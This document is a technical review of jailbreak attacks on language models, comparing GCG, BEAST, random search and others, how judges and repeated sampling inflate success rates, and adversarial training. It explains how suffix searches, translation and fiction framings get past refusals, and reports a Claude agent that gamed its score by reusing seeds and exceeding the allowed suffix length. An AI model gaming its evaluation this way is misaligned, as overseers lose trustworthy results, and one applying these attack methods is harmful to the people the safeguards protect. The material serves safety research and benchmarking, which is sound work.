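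|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-GCG-LSGM | 4.05 | 3.41 | 4.38 | 2.15 | 2.15 | 3.23 |
| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
| *Uniform guess* | 11.9 | 10.4 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| Random search | 12.03 | 9.82 | 17.45 | 12.74 | 9.62 | 12.33 |
| RAILS | 12.71 | 11.11 | 17.37 | 13.34 | 10.52 | 13.01 |
| BEAST | 12.74 | 11.34 | 17.98 | 14.91 | 10.94 | 13.58 |
| Best-of-N | 15.39 | 13.59 | 20.62 | 16.63 | 12.42 | 15.73 |

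This comparison only works if the losses are averages per token. The paper's formula sums the losses of the ten tokens, but its pseudocode averages them, and only an average fits the numbers. If Best-of-N's 15.73 were a total, the model would assign each random token a typical probability of 21%, which is far too high for the fourth-worst method.

GCG's loss of 4.43 corresponds to a typical probability of 1.2% for each target token. A uniform guess corresponds to about one in 130,000, and BEAST's loss to one in 790,000. BEAST can do worse than a uniform guess because a language model concentrates its probability on tokens that make sense, leaving a random token with much less than an equal share. The loss before any search is probably even higher, so BEAST may have reduced it and still ended above the uniform guess's 11.8.

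The order of the top methods is uncertain. The eight best, nearly all of them variants of GCG, have average losses between 3.23 and 4.43, and GCG's results on Llama-2 alone have a standard deviation of 1.3. The gap between GCG and BEAST on that model is more than five times that standard deviation. Probe sampling, which had made GCG's steps over three times faster on Llama-2, lowered the loss there only from 4.15 to 4.12, so GCG may gain little from running more than 500 steps.

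RAILS did much worse than GCG here, although its core search had nearly matched GCG's success rate on Llama-2 in Nurlanov and colleagues' test. The reason may be that useful swaps are rarer in this comparison than in a jailbreak. Suppose a swap helps only if it puts one of the ten target tokens into the suffix, where the model can copy it. Llama-2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so a random swap does this about once in 3,200 tries, or about 90 times in the whole budget. GCG draws from a shortlist of 256 tokens per position. If the gradient puts a target token on that list, GCG will try it 125 times as often as a random search would. In a jailbreak, many different suffixes can produce a compliant opening, so random swaps probably find useful changes much more often.

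### What the team removed from the attacks

The team removed most of the parts designed specifically for jailbreaking. Random search lost its template, its borrowed starting suffixes and its judge, and it had to optimise the whole target instead of the first token. Best-of-N changed even more. The original makes independent changes to a request without using the loss, but the adapted version changes a suffix and keeps each change only if the loss falls. The adapted version is therefore another random search, and its rank is weak evidence about the original attack.

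BEAST had nothing like this to remove. The original runs one beam search per request, but the team ran as many as the budget allowed and kept the best full-length suffix. This should have helped the attack.

An adaptation can also severely weaken a method. REINFORCE-GCG extends GCG by generating replies and rewarding suffixes that lead to harmful ones. The team replaced the harmfulness classifier with a count of how many tokens in each reply matched the target. Generated replies almost never match any of the ten random target tokens, so the reward is rarely higher for a better suffix than for a worse one. REINFORCE-GCG ended with a loss of about 16, far worse than plain GCG's.

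*Claudini* warns that an attack with a poor rank "is not necessarily a weak method", since it may depend on parts that don't help with random tokens. The low rank of random search is unlikely to come from a careless implementation, because Maksym Andriushchenko, who helped invent that attack, also helped supervise this study.

Boreiko and colleagues tested five attacks on real harmful requests and left the template in place. Random search came first on all ten models, averaging 89% success, compared with 28% for GCG. It also needed less computation than *Claudini* allows. On Llama-2, the median was about a third of that budget.

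The same experiments show that a low loss doesn't guarantee a jailbreak. On Gemma-7B, random search quickly made the target opening likely, but the model often refused right after it. The success rate was 46%, the lowest of the ten.

### How BEAST can rank 29th and still break Vicuna

The team removed nothing from BEAST, so its low rank needs a different explanation. The study doesn't test the interpretation that follows.

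BEAST adds only tokens that are fairly probable under the model, and it never revises them. To make a model output ten random tokens, a suffix probably has to contain very odd text, such as the target tokens themselves. BEAST would almost never propose such tokens, because the model gives a typical random token a probability of around one in a million.

A compliant opening is much easier to produce than random tokens because it is ordinary English, and once the first word is in place the rest tends to follow. Suppose refusal training has lowered the probability of "Happy" as the soup chatbot's first word to one in 10,000, while "to" and "help" still have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8. The average loss before the search begins is then 3.4, already lower than GCG's average at the end of its search for random tokens. The attack only has to make "Happy" more likely, and on a model with weak refusals,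 such as Vicuna, a few plausible words about tone or format may be enough.

*Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (Xiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a well-aligned model is extremely unlikely to produce an opening like "Sure, here is", and that forcing it wastes many iterations. This is compatible with the explanation above, because the opening can be far more likely than random tokens and still be too unlikely for a search that considers only plausible suffixes to elicit. That would fit BEAST's very different results on Vicuna and Llama-2 in the one-minute test.

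BEAST also came last in Boreiko and colleagues' test on real requests, so random targets aren't the only reason for its poor result. Even on Vicuna-13B, it succeeded on less than half as many requests as GCG.

### Search methods designed by AI agents

The team also used the 33 attacks in an experiment in automated research. It gave Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, the code and results for the existing methods and access to a cluster of GPUs, and asked it to write a search method with a lower loss. In each round, the agent used the earlier results to design a new method, then tested it. It ran about 100 experiments on random targets.

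For comparison, the team used Optuna, an automatic tuning program, to adjust the settings of 25 existing methods, with 100 trials for each. The table shows losses on new targets. "Agent A" and "Agent B" are the two best methods that Claude designed. Claude hadn't used Gemma-2-2B or Llama-3-8B during development.

| Method | Qwen-2.5 | Llama-2 | Gemma | Gemma-2 | Llama-3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
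| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
| GCG, tuned | 5.32 | 3.05 | 3.55 | 1.68 | 2.72 | 3.26 |
| I-GCG, tuned | 2.24 | 3.16 | 3.27 | 1.86 | 2.01 | 2.51 |
| ADC | 8.62 | 6.63 | 4.25 | 0.27 | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| Agent A | 0.72 | 4.17 | 3.30 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 1.85 |
| Agent B | 0.27 | 4.49 | 2.33 | 1.41 | 0.77 | 1.85 |

The agent's methods averaged 1.85, while the best tuned method averaged 2.51. Most of the advantage came from Qwen and Llama-3. On Llama-2, the agent's methods did no better than ordinary GCG, and tuned GCG beat both.

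Tuning alone lowered GCG's result to 3.26, close to the best untuned method's 3.23. Part of the advantage of some published improvements on GCG may therefore come from better settings. The team urges researchers who propose a new attack to compare it with well-tuned versions of existing attacks.

Claude mostly recombined existing ideas. Its best methods on random targets build on ADC, which puts a weighted blend of the whole vocabulary at each position in the suffix. ADC uses gradients to adjust the weights and gradually narrows each blend towards a single token. Claude added a trick from I-GCG-LSGM, which shrinks part of the gradient as it passes back through the model, and then ran many experiments to tune the settings. In a separate run, an agent based on Kimi K2.6 arrived at the same combination with different settings. Claude also tried ways to restart a stuck search, such as replacing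 a few tokens at random.

None of this was expensive by research standards. The Claude run used a $200 subscription and five A100s. A similar run with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 19 minutes per experiment, or about 32 hours for 100.

The methods also worked on a more realistic task, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model has been asked to process. The team tried to make Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore such instructions, output the single word "Hacked" in 50 test cases. One of Claude's methods succeeded in every case, while the best earlier attack succeeded in 56%. Claude had developed its method on random tokens and different models, so performance on random tokens seems to predict something about real attacks, at least those that need an exact output.

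In another experiment, Claude developed attacks directly against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. These attacks got up to 40% of 40 new harmful requests past the filter, compared with at most 10% for four earlier attacks, including GCG.

Here the agent also began to game its score, after about 95 versions, when it had run out of real improvements. It searched for lucky random seeds, started new runs from suffixes it had already found, and exceeded the permitted suffix length. The loss on the training request fell from 1.19 to 0.03, but these changes didn't help on new requests. The team could tell because it had kept the test requests hidden from the agent.

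### Making gradient search cheaper

Human researchers have also continued to speed up GCG. One method, Soft-GCG, avoids scoring candidates, which takes up nearly all of GCG's computation. Like ADC, it keeps adjustable weights for every token in the vocabulary and improves them by following the gradient. For one request, each step should take about as much computation as three forward passes, compared with 515 for GCG, so 2,000 steps are roughly equivalent to 12 steps of GCG.

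*Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) reports that Soft-GCG took 2.5 minutes and had a higher success rate than GCG, which took 81 minutes on the same hardware. Loading the model was the main bottleneck in the Soft-GCG run. But the researchers made only one suffix for each configuration, and they suggest that this kind of search may work less well on larger models. *Claudini* gives another reason for caution, because two methods of this general type, ADC and PGD, did about as well as GCG with equal computation, while two others, Reg-Relax and COLD-Attack, came last.

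*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) keeps GCG's candidate scoring but replaces the exact gradient with a predicted one. A fitted linear formula predicts the gradient from the model's internal state partway through a forward pass, so the attack needs no backward pass. This produced 2 to 2.4 times as many successful attacks per second, with similar success rates. On Llama-2, the success rate was 19% with the predicted gradient and 17% with the exact one.

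GCG with its original settings wouldn't get that speed-up, because it uses almost none of its compute on the gradient. Ciosek and colleagues' version of GCG took only about 5 to 10 seconds per request, so it must have been a much smaller search in which the gradient was a larger share of the work. The formula also has to be refitted for each model.

Xiao and colleagues kept the individual steps the same but split them across several runs. Their method, BOSS, replaces one run of 500 steps with ten runs of 30, then continues the four most promising suffixes for 50 steps each, which keeps the total at 500. With GCG's steps, this raised the success rate of a shared suffix on Llama-2 from 44% to 79%, and they report that it also took less time.

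Much of the gain depends on how BOSS picks suffixes. GCG uses only the average loss over the training requests, which can be low even when a suffix fails badly on a few of them. BOSS also uses the number of requests with a low loss and the loss on the hardest requests. The success rate was 55% when the researchers used this rule only to choose which suffixes to continue, and 65% when they used it only to choose the final suffix.

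Xiu and colleagues changed the target instead. Their attack generates several replies in each round, picks a harmful and relevant one, and uses it as the next target in place of a fixed opening, so the search aims at something the model is already fairly likely to write. The attack lengthens the suffix only when a request proves difficult. The team reports a 100% success rate on 40 open models with up to 32 billion weights, after about 137 iterations on average. They ran other gradient attacks on four models, and the best of those attacks averaged a 53% success rate.

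The number of iterations understates how much compute this attack uses, because each round also generates and scores complete replies. The scoring system that judged success used much the same criteria as the one that chose the targets, which may have given this attack an advantage over the others.

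## How the judge and the number of attempts change the success rate

Published jailbreak success rates are based on different judges and different numbers of responses per request, and these choices can affect the rate more than the attack does. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three open models. Translating requests into rarely used languages worked 96.0% of the time when keyword matching was the judge, but only 2.7% of the time when a language model judged whether the replies answered the request. The judge matters for the fast attacks because the evaluations of BEAST and LIAR both used keyword matching and allowed several responses per request.

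### Eight attacks and three judges

The team attacked Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B with 50 AdvBench requests and judged the responses in three ways. The first was keyword matching. The second was a classifier trained on pairs of responses that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. The third was Qwen3-30B, a general language model, which applied the written criteria of the StrongREJECT benchmark. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the three attacked models.

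| Attack | What it does to the request | Keywords | Classifier | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | translates it into four languages | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| PAIR | has a second model revise it | 91.3 | 46.0 | 20.7 |
| Rewriting | has the target itself rephrase it | 88.0 | 15.3 | 22.7 |
| GCG | adds a suffix found with gradients | 66.0 | 21.3 | 26.7 |
| DeepInception | sets it in layers of fiction | 66.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
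| AutoDAN (Liu's version) | evolves handwritten prompts | 63.3 | 6.7 | 36.7 |
| Persuasive prompts | adds persuasive arguments | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |
| In-context attack | puts 20 compliant examples before it | 14.0 | 1.3 | 15.3 |

The translation attack drops from first place to last because many of the replies neither refuse nor answer the request. The attack sends each request in Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, then translates the replies back into English. Nguyen and colleagues read one selected reply from Vicuna for each of the 50 requests and found that 31 only translated the request. For example, a chatbot that receives "Explain how to make soup" in Zulu might reply "Explain how to make soup" in English. Keyword matching counts this reply as a success because it contains no apology.

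The model judge isn't always the strictest. It passed 37.3% of the DeepInception cases, while the classifier passed none. On Vicuna, the model judge passed 100% of the persuasive prompts, compared with 92% for keyword matching. Keyword matching can miss a real success if a compliant answer contains a listed phrase. The list that Sadasivan and colleagues used for BEAST includes "illegal" and "Hello!", which could easily appear in such an answer.

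On Vicuna, GCG's success rate was 90% when judged by keywords, 36% by the classifier and 34% by the model judge. This comparison is cleaner than the one for translation because GCG produced only one reply per request, so the judges could not pick among several. GCG's rank hardly changed, though, from a tie for fourth by keywords to third by the classifier and fourth by the model judge.

With 50 requests per model, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The team ran the full experiment once and had no human labels to establish which judge was right. Its records also don't fully show which replies each judge received when an attack produced several. Qwen3-30B wrote the persuasive prompts that it later judged, which may have helped them reach first place, but it also guided PAIR, which ranked sixth under the same judge.

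### How StrongREJECT scores a reply

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) introduced the benchmark in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. They had tried to reproduce an earlier result, a 43% success rate on GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic, and found that the full replies were mostly empty or incoherent. Their judge therefore checks for a refusal and also rates how specific and how convincing the reply is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

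$$\text{score} = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

where $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, $s$ is the rating for specificity and $c$ is the rating for convincingness. Subtracting 2 and dividing by 8 puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose the soup chatbot replies "Heat some vegetables until they are done." A judge might give this 2 for specificity and 3 for convincingness, for a score of (2 + 3 − 2) / 8 = 0.375. Nguyen and colleagues required a score above 0.5, so they would count this as a failure. A full recipe rated 5 and 4 would score 0.875 and count as a success. The judge must also treat a reply with no useful information as a refusal, so a reply that only repeats the request scores zero.

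The model judge gave few intermediate scores. Its average score for Vicuna's replies to GCG attacks was 0.33, almost the same as the 34% success rate, as we would expect if nearly every reply scored 0 or 1. A somewhat different threshold would probably have changed the success rate very little.

Souly and colleagues compared several judges with human ratings of 1,361 replies. On a 0-to-1 scale, keyword matching scored replies 0.48 too high on average, while the StrongREJECT criteria scored them only 0.01 too high. Keyword matching also did poorly at ranking jailbreaks by effectiveness. On GPT-3.5, its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, compared with 0.85 for StrongREJECT.

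One reason for the gap is that a jailbreak can get past a model's refusal but make its answers worse. To measure this effect separately from refusals, Souly and colleagues ran 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model fine-tuned not to refuse. The jailbreaks that did most to stop other models from refusing tended to lower both the quality of Dolphin's answers and GPT-4o's score on harmless exam questions.

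### How accurate are the model judges?

Souly and colleagues tested their criteria mainly with GPT-4o mini, so their results don't establish how accurate Qwen3-30B is. The closest evidence is in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026), where a different Qwen model applied the same criteria. Its verdicts matched human labels for 89.5% of the 400 replies in one set and 93.0% of the 330 in another. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because only 73 of the 330 replies were successes, so a judge that rejected every reply would have been right 78% of the time.

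*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is much more pessimistic about automated judges. People labeled 6,642 replies that a small model trained to give StrongREJECT scores had marked as harmful. By the paper's counts, they judged only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages, but its description of the ratings supports the counts.) On a balanced sample of these replies, four other automated judges did little better than chance on average.

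These findings are compatible because the second study left out every reply that the first judge had marked as safe, including the plain refusals that almost any judge would get right. The near-chance accuracy it found therefore doesn't apply to all replies, but it does apply to the kind an attacker finds by generating thousands and keeping whatever a judge accepts.

Judges can also make an attack look weaker than it is. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared judges' verdicts with human ones on 596 replies. Three general language models caught between 6% and 65% of the real successes, and using the worst one would give less than a tenth of the true success rate. A dedicated classifier caught 97.4% of the successes, and 83.5% of the replies it flagged were real successes, so using it would give about 1.17 times the true rate on this sample.

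### What extra attempts do

Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna by changing how many attempts each one got. DeepInception originally got one reply per request and succeeded on 32%, while the rewriting attack got five separate searches of up to five rounds each and succeeded on 64%. With five replies for DeepInception and one search of up to five rounds for rewriting, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%, as scored by the model judge.

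This doesn't mean DeepInception is better for the same amount of computation. A single rewriting search has fewer starting points as well as fewer replies, and rewriting also uses computation to rephrase the request and check for refusals.

As a control, the team used no attack and sent each of the 50 requests to Llama-2 unchanged 100 times, at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used. With one reply per request, the success rate had been zero by all three judges. With 100 replies per request, it was 100% by keywords, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the model judge. One of the researchers also read the replies and, using informal criteria, put the rate at about 42%.

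Llama-2 could have reached 100% while still refusing most of the time. If 5% of its replies to each request avoided the listed phrases, 99.4% of requests would have at least one reply without them in 100 attempts. Some of the replies were incoherent text containing words from the request. But if the model judge and the informal reading are roughly right, Llama-2 also gave real answers to 40 to 50% of the requests, which a test with one reply per request would have missed.

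Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 1% of failed replies and its mistakes are independent. For an attack that never works, the chance of at least one false success per request is:

| Replies per request | False successes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 5 | 5% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 100 | 63% |

A judge's error rate that barely matters for one reply can account for most of the reported successes after 100 attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this problem in Best-of-N, although human review guarded against it in the original experiments.

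Sampling extra replies can still be a good use of an attacker's computation. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) added repeated sampling to BEAST, GCG and three other attacks. GCG normally generates one reply at the end, which takes less than 0.01% of its computation. Moving some computation from searching to sampling raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points without increasing the total, or matched the original success rates with as little as a hundredth of the computation.

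Beyer and colleagues found that many common search methods did little to make the replies more harmful. This would explain why sampling before the search finished worked so well. However, they judged the replies with StrongREJECT, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests some of the extra successes could be the judge's mistakes. Leo Schwinn worked on both studies.

### When two success rates are comparable

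*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for comparing success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the rates must estimate quantities worth comparing. A medical trial would fail this condition if it compared two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate must accurately measure what it is supposed to.

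Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of the first problem is a paper that reported a success rate of 89% on Llama-2-13B for its own attack, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for GCG. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies how the model samples its reply. It used 49 settings with eight replies each and submitted the most promising of the 392 replies to the judge, while GCG got one reply. A request with a 1% chance of success per reply would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the two rates don't show which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG a similar number of tries by testing 392 of the 500 suffixes it produces during a search.

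They also checked whether the sampling settings themselves made Llama-2 easier to break. With one reply per request, the success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. With 49 replies, it rose with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered the chance of success on many requests but raised it from almost zero to a small chance on others, and over many attempts a small chance per reply adds up to a larger chance of at least one success.

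In another test, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unchanged requests to Llama-2-7B 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0, and measured a success rate of 83%. The best jailbreak in an earlier comparison, the random search by Andriushchenko and colleagues, had reached 88% on the same model with a different judge. Many of the 160 requests weren't harmful, so this result is weaker evidence against the jailbreak than it looks. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and the earlier comparison had found that Llama-2 answered 31% of the set on the first try. Chouldechova and colleagues raise this problem themselves, and they recommend repeatedly sampling the plain request as a baseline for any attack that gets several attempts.

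Using the same judge for every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, the expected reported rate is

$$\text{reported rate} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly passes. Suppose an attack truly works half the time on two models. On the first, the judge catches 76% of successes and passes 16% of failures, so the reported rate is 46%. On the second, it catches 90% and passes 30%, so the reported rate is 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both models, but the second looks considerably less safe.

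The choice of judge also seems to have affected the results of the random-search attack. The attack succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when scored by keyword matching. The rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet when scored by a GPT-based judge, so the order of the two models reversed.

### What this means for BEAST and LIAR

BEAST's 89% success rate on Vicuna-7B is the share of requests for which at least one of five replies contained no refusal phrase. It isn't directly comparable with GCG rates based on one reply. The comparison within the BEAST paper is more consistent because Sadasivan and colleagues describe the same five-reply test for every prompt. If they also applied it to the plain requests, which succeeded 7% of the time, repeated sampling alone can't explain BEAST's result.

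Their human check agreed closely with keyword matching, which partly addresses the problem with keywords. If half of the keyword successes had merely repeated the request, as with the translation attack, the workers should have noticed. Because the workers ignored the suffix, they could also reject an answer to a question that appeared only in the suffix.

But the workers only said whether a reply answered the prompt, whereas the StrongREJECT judge also rates how specific and convincing it is. The paper also doesn't explain how the team chose which of the five replies to show the workers. If the team chose replies that had already passed keyword matching, the check measures how often those replies were real jailbreaks, not how often a typical reply would be one.

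The check covers only Vicuna-7B, and a suffix's changes to the request may matter more on other models. In one of the paper's examples, the suffix turns a request for a false news story into one for an April Fools' joke, and Llama-2 writes about a faked alien invasion. Judges also disagreed about relevance in the paper's separate experiment on false answers, where people rated 78% of Vicuna's replies relevant to the original question and GPT-4 rated only 45.5% relevant.

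In the later tests of BEAST on Vicuna, the team that allowed ten replies per request reported by far the highest success rate, though the requests and judges also differed. An attacker who can ask several times may reasonably care more about that rate, but the lower rates from tests with one reply are more useful to a developer who wants to know how reliably one prompt works.

The LIAR results are less well defended against these objections, because Beetham and colleagues supported their keyword results only with sample replies. They also scored only the opening of each reply, which seems to be a smaller problem than the keywords themselves. Lengthening the replies from 32 to 150 tokens lowered the success rate on Vicuna-7B by about nine percentage points. Shortening them to 10 tokens also lowered it, by about three points, so some of the variation is probably chance. Longer replies don't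 help keyword matching recognise when a fluent reply answers a different question.

LIAR's result on Llama-2 is hard to reconcile with Nguyen and colleagues' control. LIAR reached 4% in 100 attempts, while the control reached 100% with the same number of attempts, no suffixes and a similar judge. The difference may come from how the two teams generated replies. If LIAR's target always produced its most likely next token, only a change of suffix could change the reply, whereas random sampling gives a different reply each time. The two teams may also have used different sets of refusal phrases.

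## Testing refusal training with fast attacks

A developer can test refusal training by sending a model a fixed list of harmful requests and counting the refusals. This measures how the model usually behaves when people ask plainly. An automated attack searches for additions to each request that make the model comply, so it tests the model at its worst. For requests $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the two tests estimate

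$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(\text{comply} \mid x_i) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{s}\; p(\text{comply} \mid x_i, s)$$

where the maximum is over every suffix $s$ that the attacker could add.

No program can try every suffix, so a search only shows that the worst case is at least as bad as what it found. BEAST rarely broke Llama-2-7B, so a developer who ran no other attack might have thought its refusal training was very strong. Random search with a template later broke the same model on every request in its test. A fast attack is useful because a developer can run it on each new version of a model, but it may fail only because it is weak.

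### Why the first few tokens matter

Suppose the soup chatbot opens its reply with "Sorry" 99% of the time and with "Happy to help" 1% of the time. After "Happy to help", it gives the recipe 90% of the time, so its overall chance of giving the recipe is 0.9%. A suffix that raises the chance of "Happy to help" to 80% raises the chance of a recipe to 72%, even if it has no effect on how the chatbot continues after that opening.

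Qi and colleagues (2025) found that current refusal training mainly affects the first few tokens of the reply. Researchers call this shallow alignment. It explains why a search can do well with a target of only a few words, and why an attacker who can write the start of the reply (known as prefilling) often needs no search.

Ben-Tov and colleagues traced how a GCG suffix affects those first tokens, mostly in the small Gemma 2 model. Attention is the only part of the model that carries information between tokens, so they blocked attention from the suffix to one group of later tokens at a time in 1,000 successful jailbreaks. Nearly every attack failed when they blocked the path to the few fixed tokens that the chat template puts between the user's message and the reply. Blocking the path to the opening words of the reply only occasionally made a difference.

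They also tried the reverse. For 300 pairs of failed and successful attacks on the same request, they copied the attention output at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one. This alone made most of the failed attacks succeed.

To test whether the suffix does more than make "Sure" the first word, the team wrote the compliant opening for the model and blocked the path again. For most suffixes, more than 60% of the attacks still failed. The suffixes therefore also help the model keep complying, although GCG's loss rewards only the opening.

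To measure a suffix's influence, let $y$ be the total attention output at the last template token in some layer, and let $u$ be the part of it that comes from the suffix. The suffix's dominance score is

$$D = \frac{u \cdot y}{\lVert y \rVert^2}$$

If $y = (4, 0)$ and $u = (3, 1)$, the score is 12/16 = 0.75. The scores of all the tokens add up to 1. GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as other suffixes, including handwritten jailbreaks, while the harmful request's own score fell to almost nothing. The request therefore hardly affects the point from which the model starts its reply, which may be why one suffix can work on many requests. The evidence for this explanation is moderate. Across 350 suffixes, the correlation between dominance and the share of requests a suffix worked on was 0.55 in the most predictive layer. The team studied only GCG, and BEAST's more natural suffixes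 may work differently.

### Success plotted against computation

A success rate after ten attempts doesn't show whether an attack succeeded on the first attempt or the tenth. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi and colleagues plot success against the computation an attacker has used. For each number of steps, they record the share of requests broken so far and the average FLOPs spent per request, and they stop adding FLOPs for a request once the attack succeeds. Their main summary measure is the average FLOPs per request at which the attack first reaches a 50% success rate.

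For example, suppose an attack uses 10 units of compute per step and is tried on four requests. It succeeds on one at the first step and another at the third, and fails on the other two. After three steps it has succeeded on half the requests, using an average of (10 + 30 + 30 + 30)/4 = 25 units per request.

The team ran three attacks, GCG, PAIR and JailBroken, for up to ten steps each on 200 HarmBench requests, and repeated every run with ten random seeds. JailBroken sends the request in a randomly chosen handwritten disguise, such as a role-play scene or an encoding. Llama-3.1-8B judged the replies.

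Six of the models show the effect of further training. Tulu 3 is an open model series whose developers released a version from each stage of training. The supervised stage trains the base model on example conversations. The preference stage trains it on pairs of better and worse replies, and the final stage uses reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with extra reinforcement learning for safety. Computation is in trillions of FLOPs, and "never" means the attack didn't reach 50% in ten steps.

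| Model | GCG success | PAIR success | JailBroken success | GCG, compute to 50% | PAIR, compute to 50% | JailBroken, compute to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, base | 100% | 100% | 100% | 59 | 11 | 9 |
| Tulu 3, supervised | 31% | 42% | 50% | never | never | 52 |
| Tulu 3, preference | 52% | 75% | 67% | 521 | 80 | 41 |
| Tulu 3, reinforcement | 54% | 79% | 90% | 504 | 72 | 26 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36% | 98% | 86% | never | 31 | 21 |
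| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 67% | 75% | 83% | 189 | 45 | 25 |

The supervised version of Tulu 3 resisted all three attacks best, and later training stages undid part of its protection. The same pattern appeared on 100 requests from JailbreakBench, though some of those overlap with HarmBench. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained too few attacks and that rewarding the model only for correct answers reduced its incentive to refuse, but they didn't test either explanation. Whatever the cause, a developer who tests refusals after the supervised stage needs to test them again before release.

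Safety training made PAIR less successful against Qwen3-4B but nearly doubled GCG's success rate. The team points out that the training used attacks in natural language, while GCG's suffixes are gibberish. That could explain why the training didn't help against GCG, but not why it made the model more vulnerable to it. On JailbreakBench, GCG's success rate rose even more, from 28% to 63%, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

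The safety training also protected some subjects better than others. JailBroken needed about five times as much computation to reach 50% success for harassment as for cybercrime. For cybercrime and other illegal activities, it gained more success per FLOP against the safety-trained model than against the original.

### How far to trust the curves

The team ran GCG for only ten steps and scored 128 candidates per step. The total of 1,280 is 0.5% of the 256,000 scored in the original attack. They didn't include BEAST, although they could easily have added a run with k = 3, which requires scoring only 351 candidates.

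GCG took 3 to 10 GPU-hours per model for the 200 requests on an L40S, a 48-gigabyte data-centre card, or 54 to 180 seconds per request. At the same pace, 500 steps would take between 45 minutes and two and a half hours per request. PAIR and JailBroken took half an hour to an hour for the whole set, or 9 to 18 seconds per request. The GCG column therefore shows what the attack achieves in about one to three minutes per request, and "never" means only that it didn't succeed in that time.

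The judge is another weak point. It received the attack's prompt, not the original request, so it couldn't detect when an attack had drifted off the subject. In one of the paper's examples, PAIR starts from a request about pirating files and ends with a question about sharing open-source software. The model gives ordinary advice, and the judge counts it as a success. This probably makes PAIR's success rates too high. GCG's ten steps also gave the judge up to ten replies per request, and none of the three attacks sent the plain request ten times as a control.

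The team counts the judge's computation as part of the attack, so the judge also affects the computation figures behind the paper's finding about model size. From the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion weights to the one with 7 billion, the computation needed to reach 50% rose 20-fold for GCG but only 2.8-fold for JailBroken. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects much better against gradient attacks than against templates that need little computation.

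Most of that difference comes from how much compute each step takes. A JailBroken step consists of one reply from the target and one verdict from the judge, which has eight billion weights and processes a long prompt. At the text lengths given in the paper, the judge accounts for at least 90% of the compute, so a step against the larger model takes only about 10% more than one against the smaller model. A GCG step takes nearly five times as much against the larger model, because each step runs the target more than a hundred times. Adjusting for this, the larger model took roughly four times as many steps to break with GCG and two and a half times as many with JailBroken. The success rates do support the paper's conclusion, because GCG's fell from 99% to 73% and JailBroken's only from 99% to 94%.

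The absolute figures are also uncertain. For Tulu's base model, the paper's formula and text lengths give about 36 trillion FLOPs for one step of JailBroken, but the paper reports 9 trillion to reach 50%. The GCG figure is too low by a similar factor. Ratios between models should be more reliable than the totals.

### Training on the attacks

A developer who finds that an attack works can train the model to refuse the attack's prompts, a method called adversarial training. HarmBench did this with GCG in 2024 to make a model called R2D2, storing partly optimised suffixes so that not every search had to start from scratch.

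Andriushchenko's team then jailbroke R2D2 on all 50 of their requests. Their main template had failed, so they switched to one built around an example of a compliant answer and combined it with random search. The example may have contributed more to the result than the search. R2D2 had learned to refuse requests with GCG suffixes, but this didn't carry over to a different kind of prompt.

Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, studied how far such training carries over from short suffixes to long ones. They minimised

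$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(\text{refusal} \mid x, s)\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(\text{answer} \mid x')\big]$$

where $x$ is a harmful request, $s$ is a suffix that GCG has just found for it, and $x'$ is an ordinary request. The first term teaches the model to refuse under attack. The second keeps it useful, and with $\alpha = 0.2$ it gets most of the weight.

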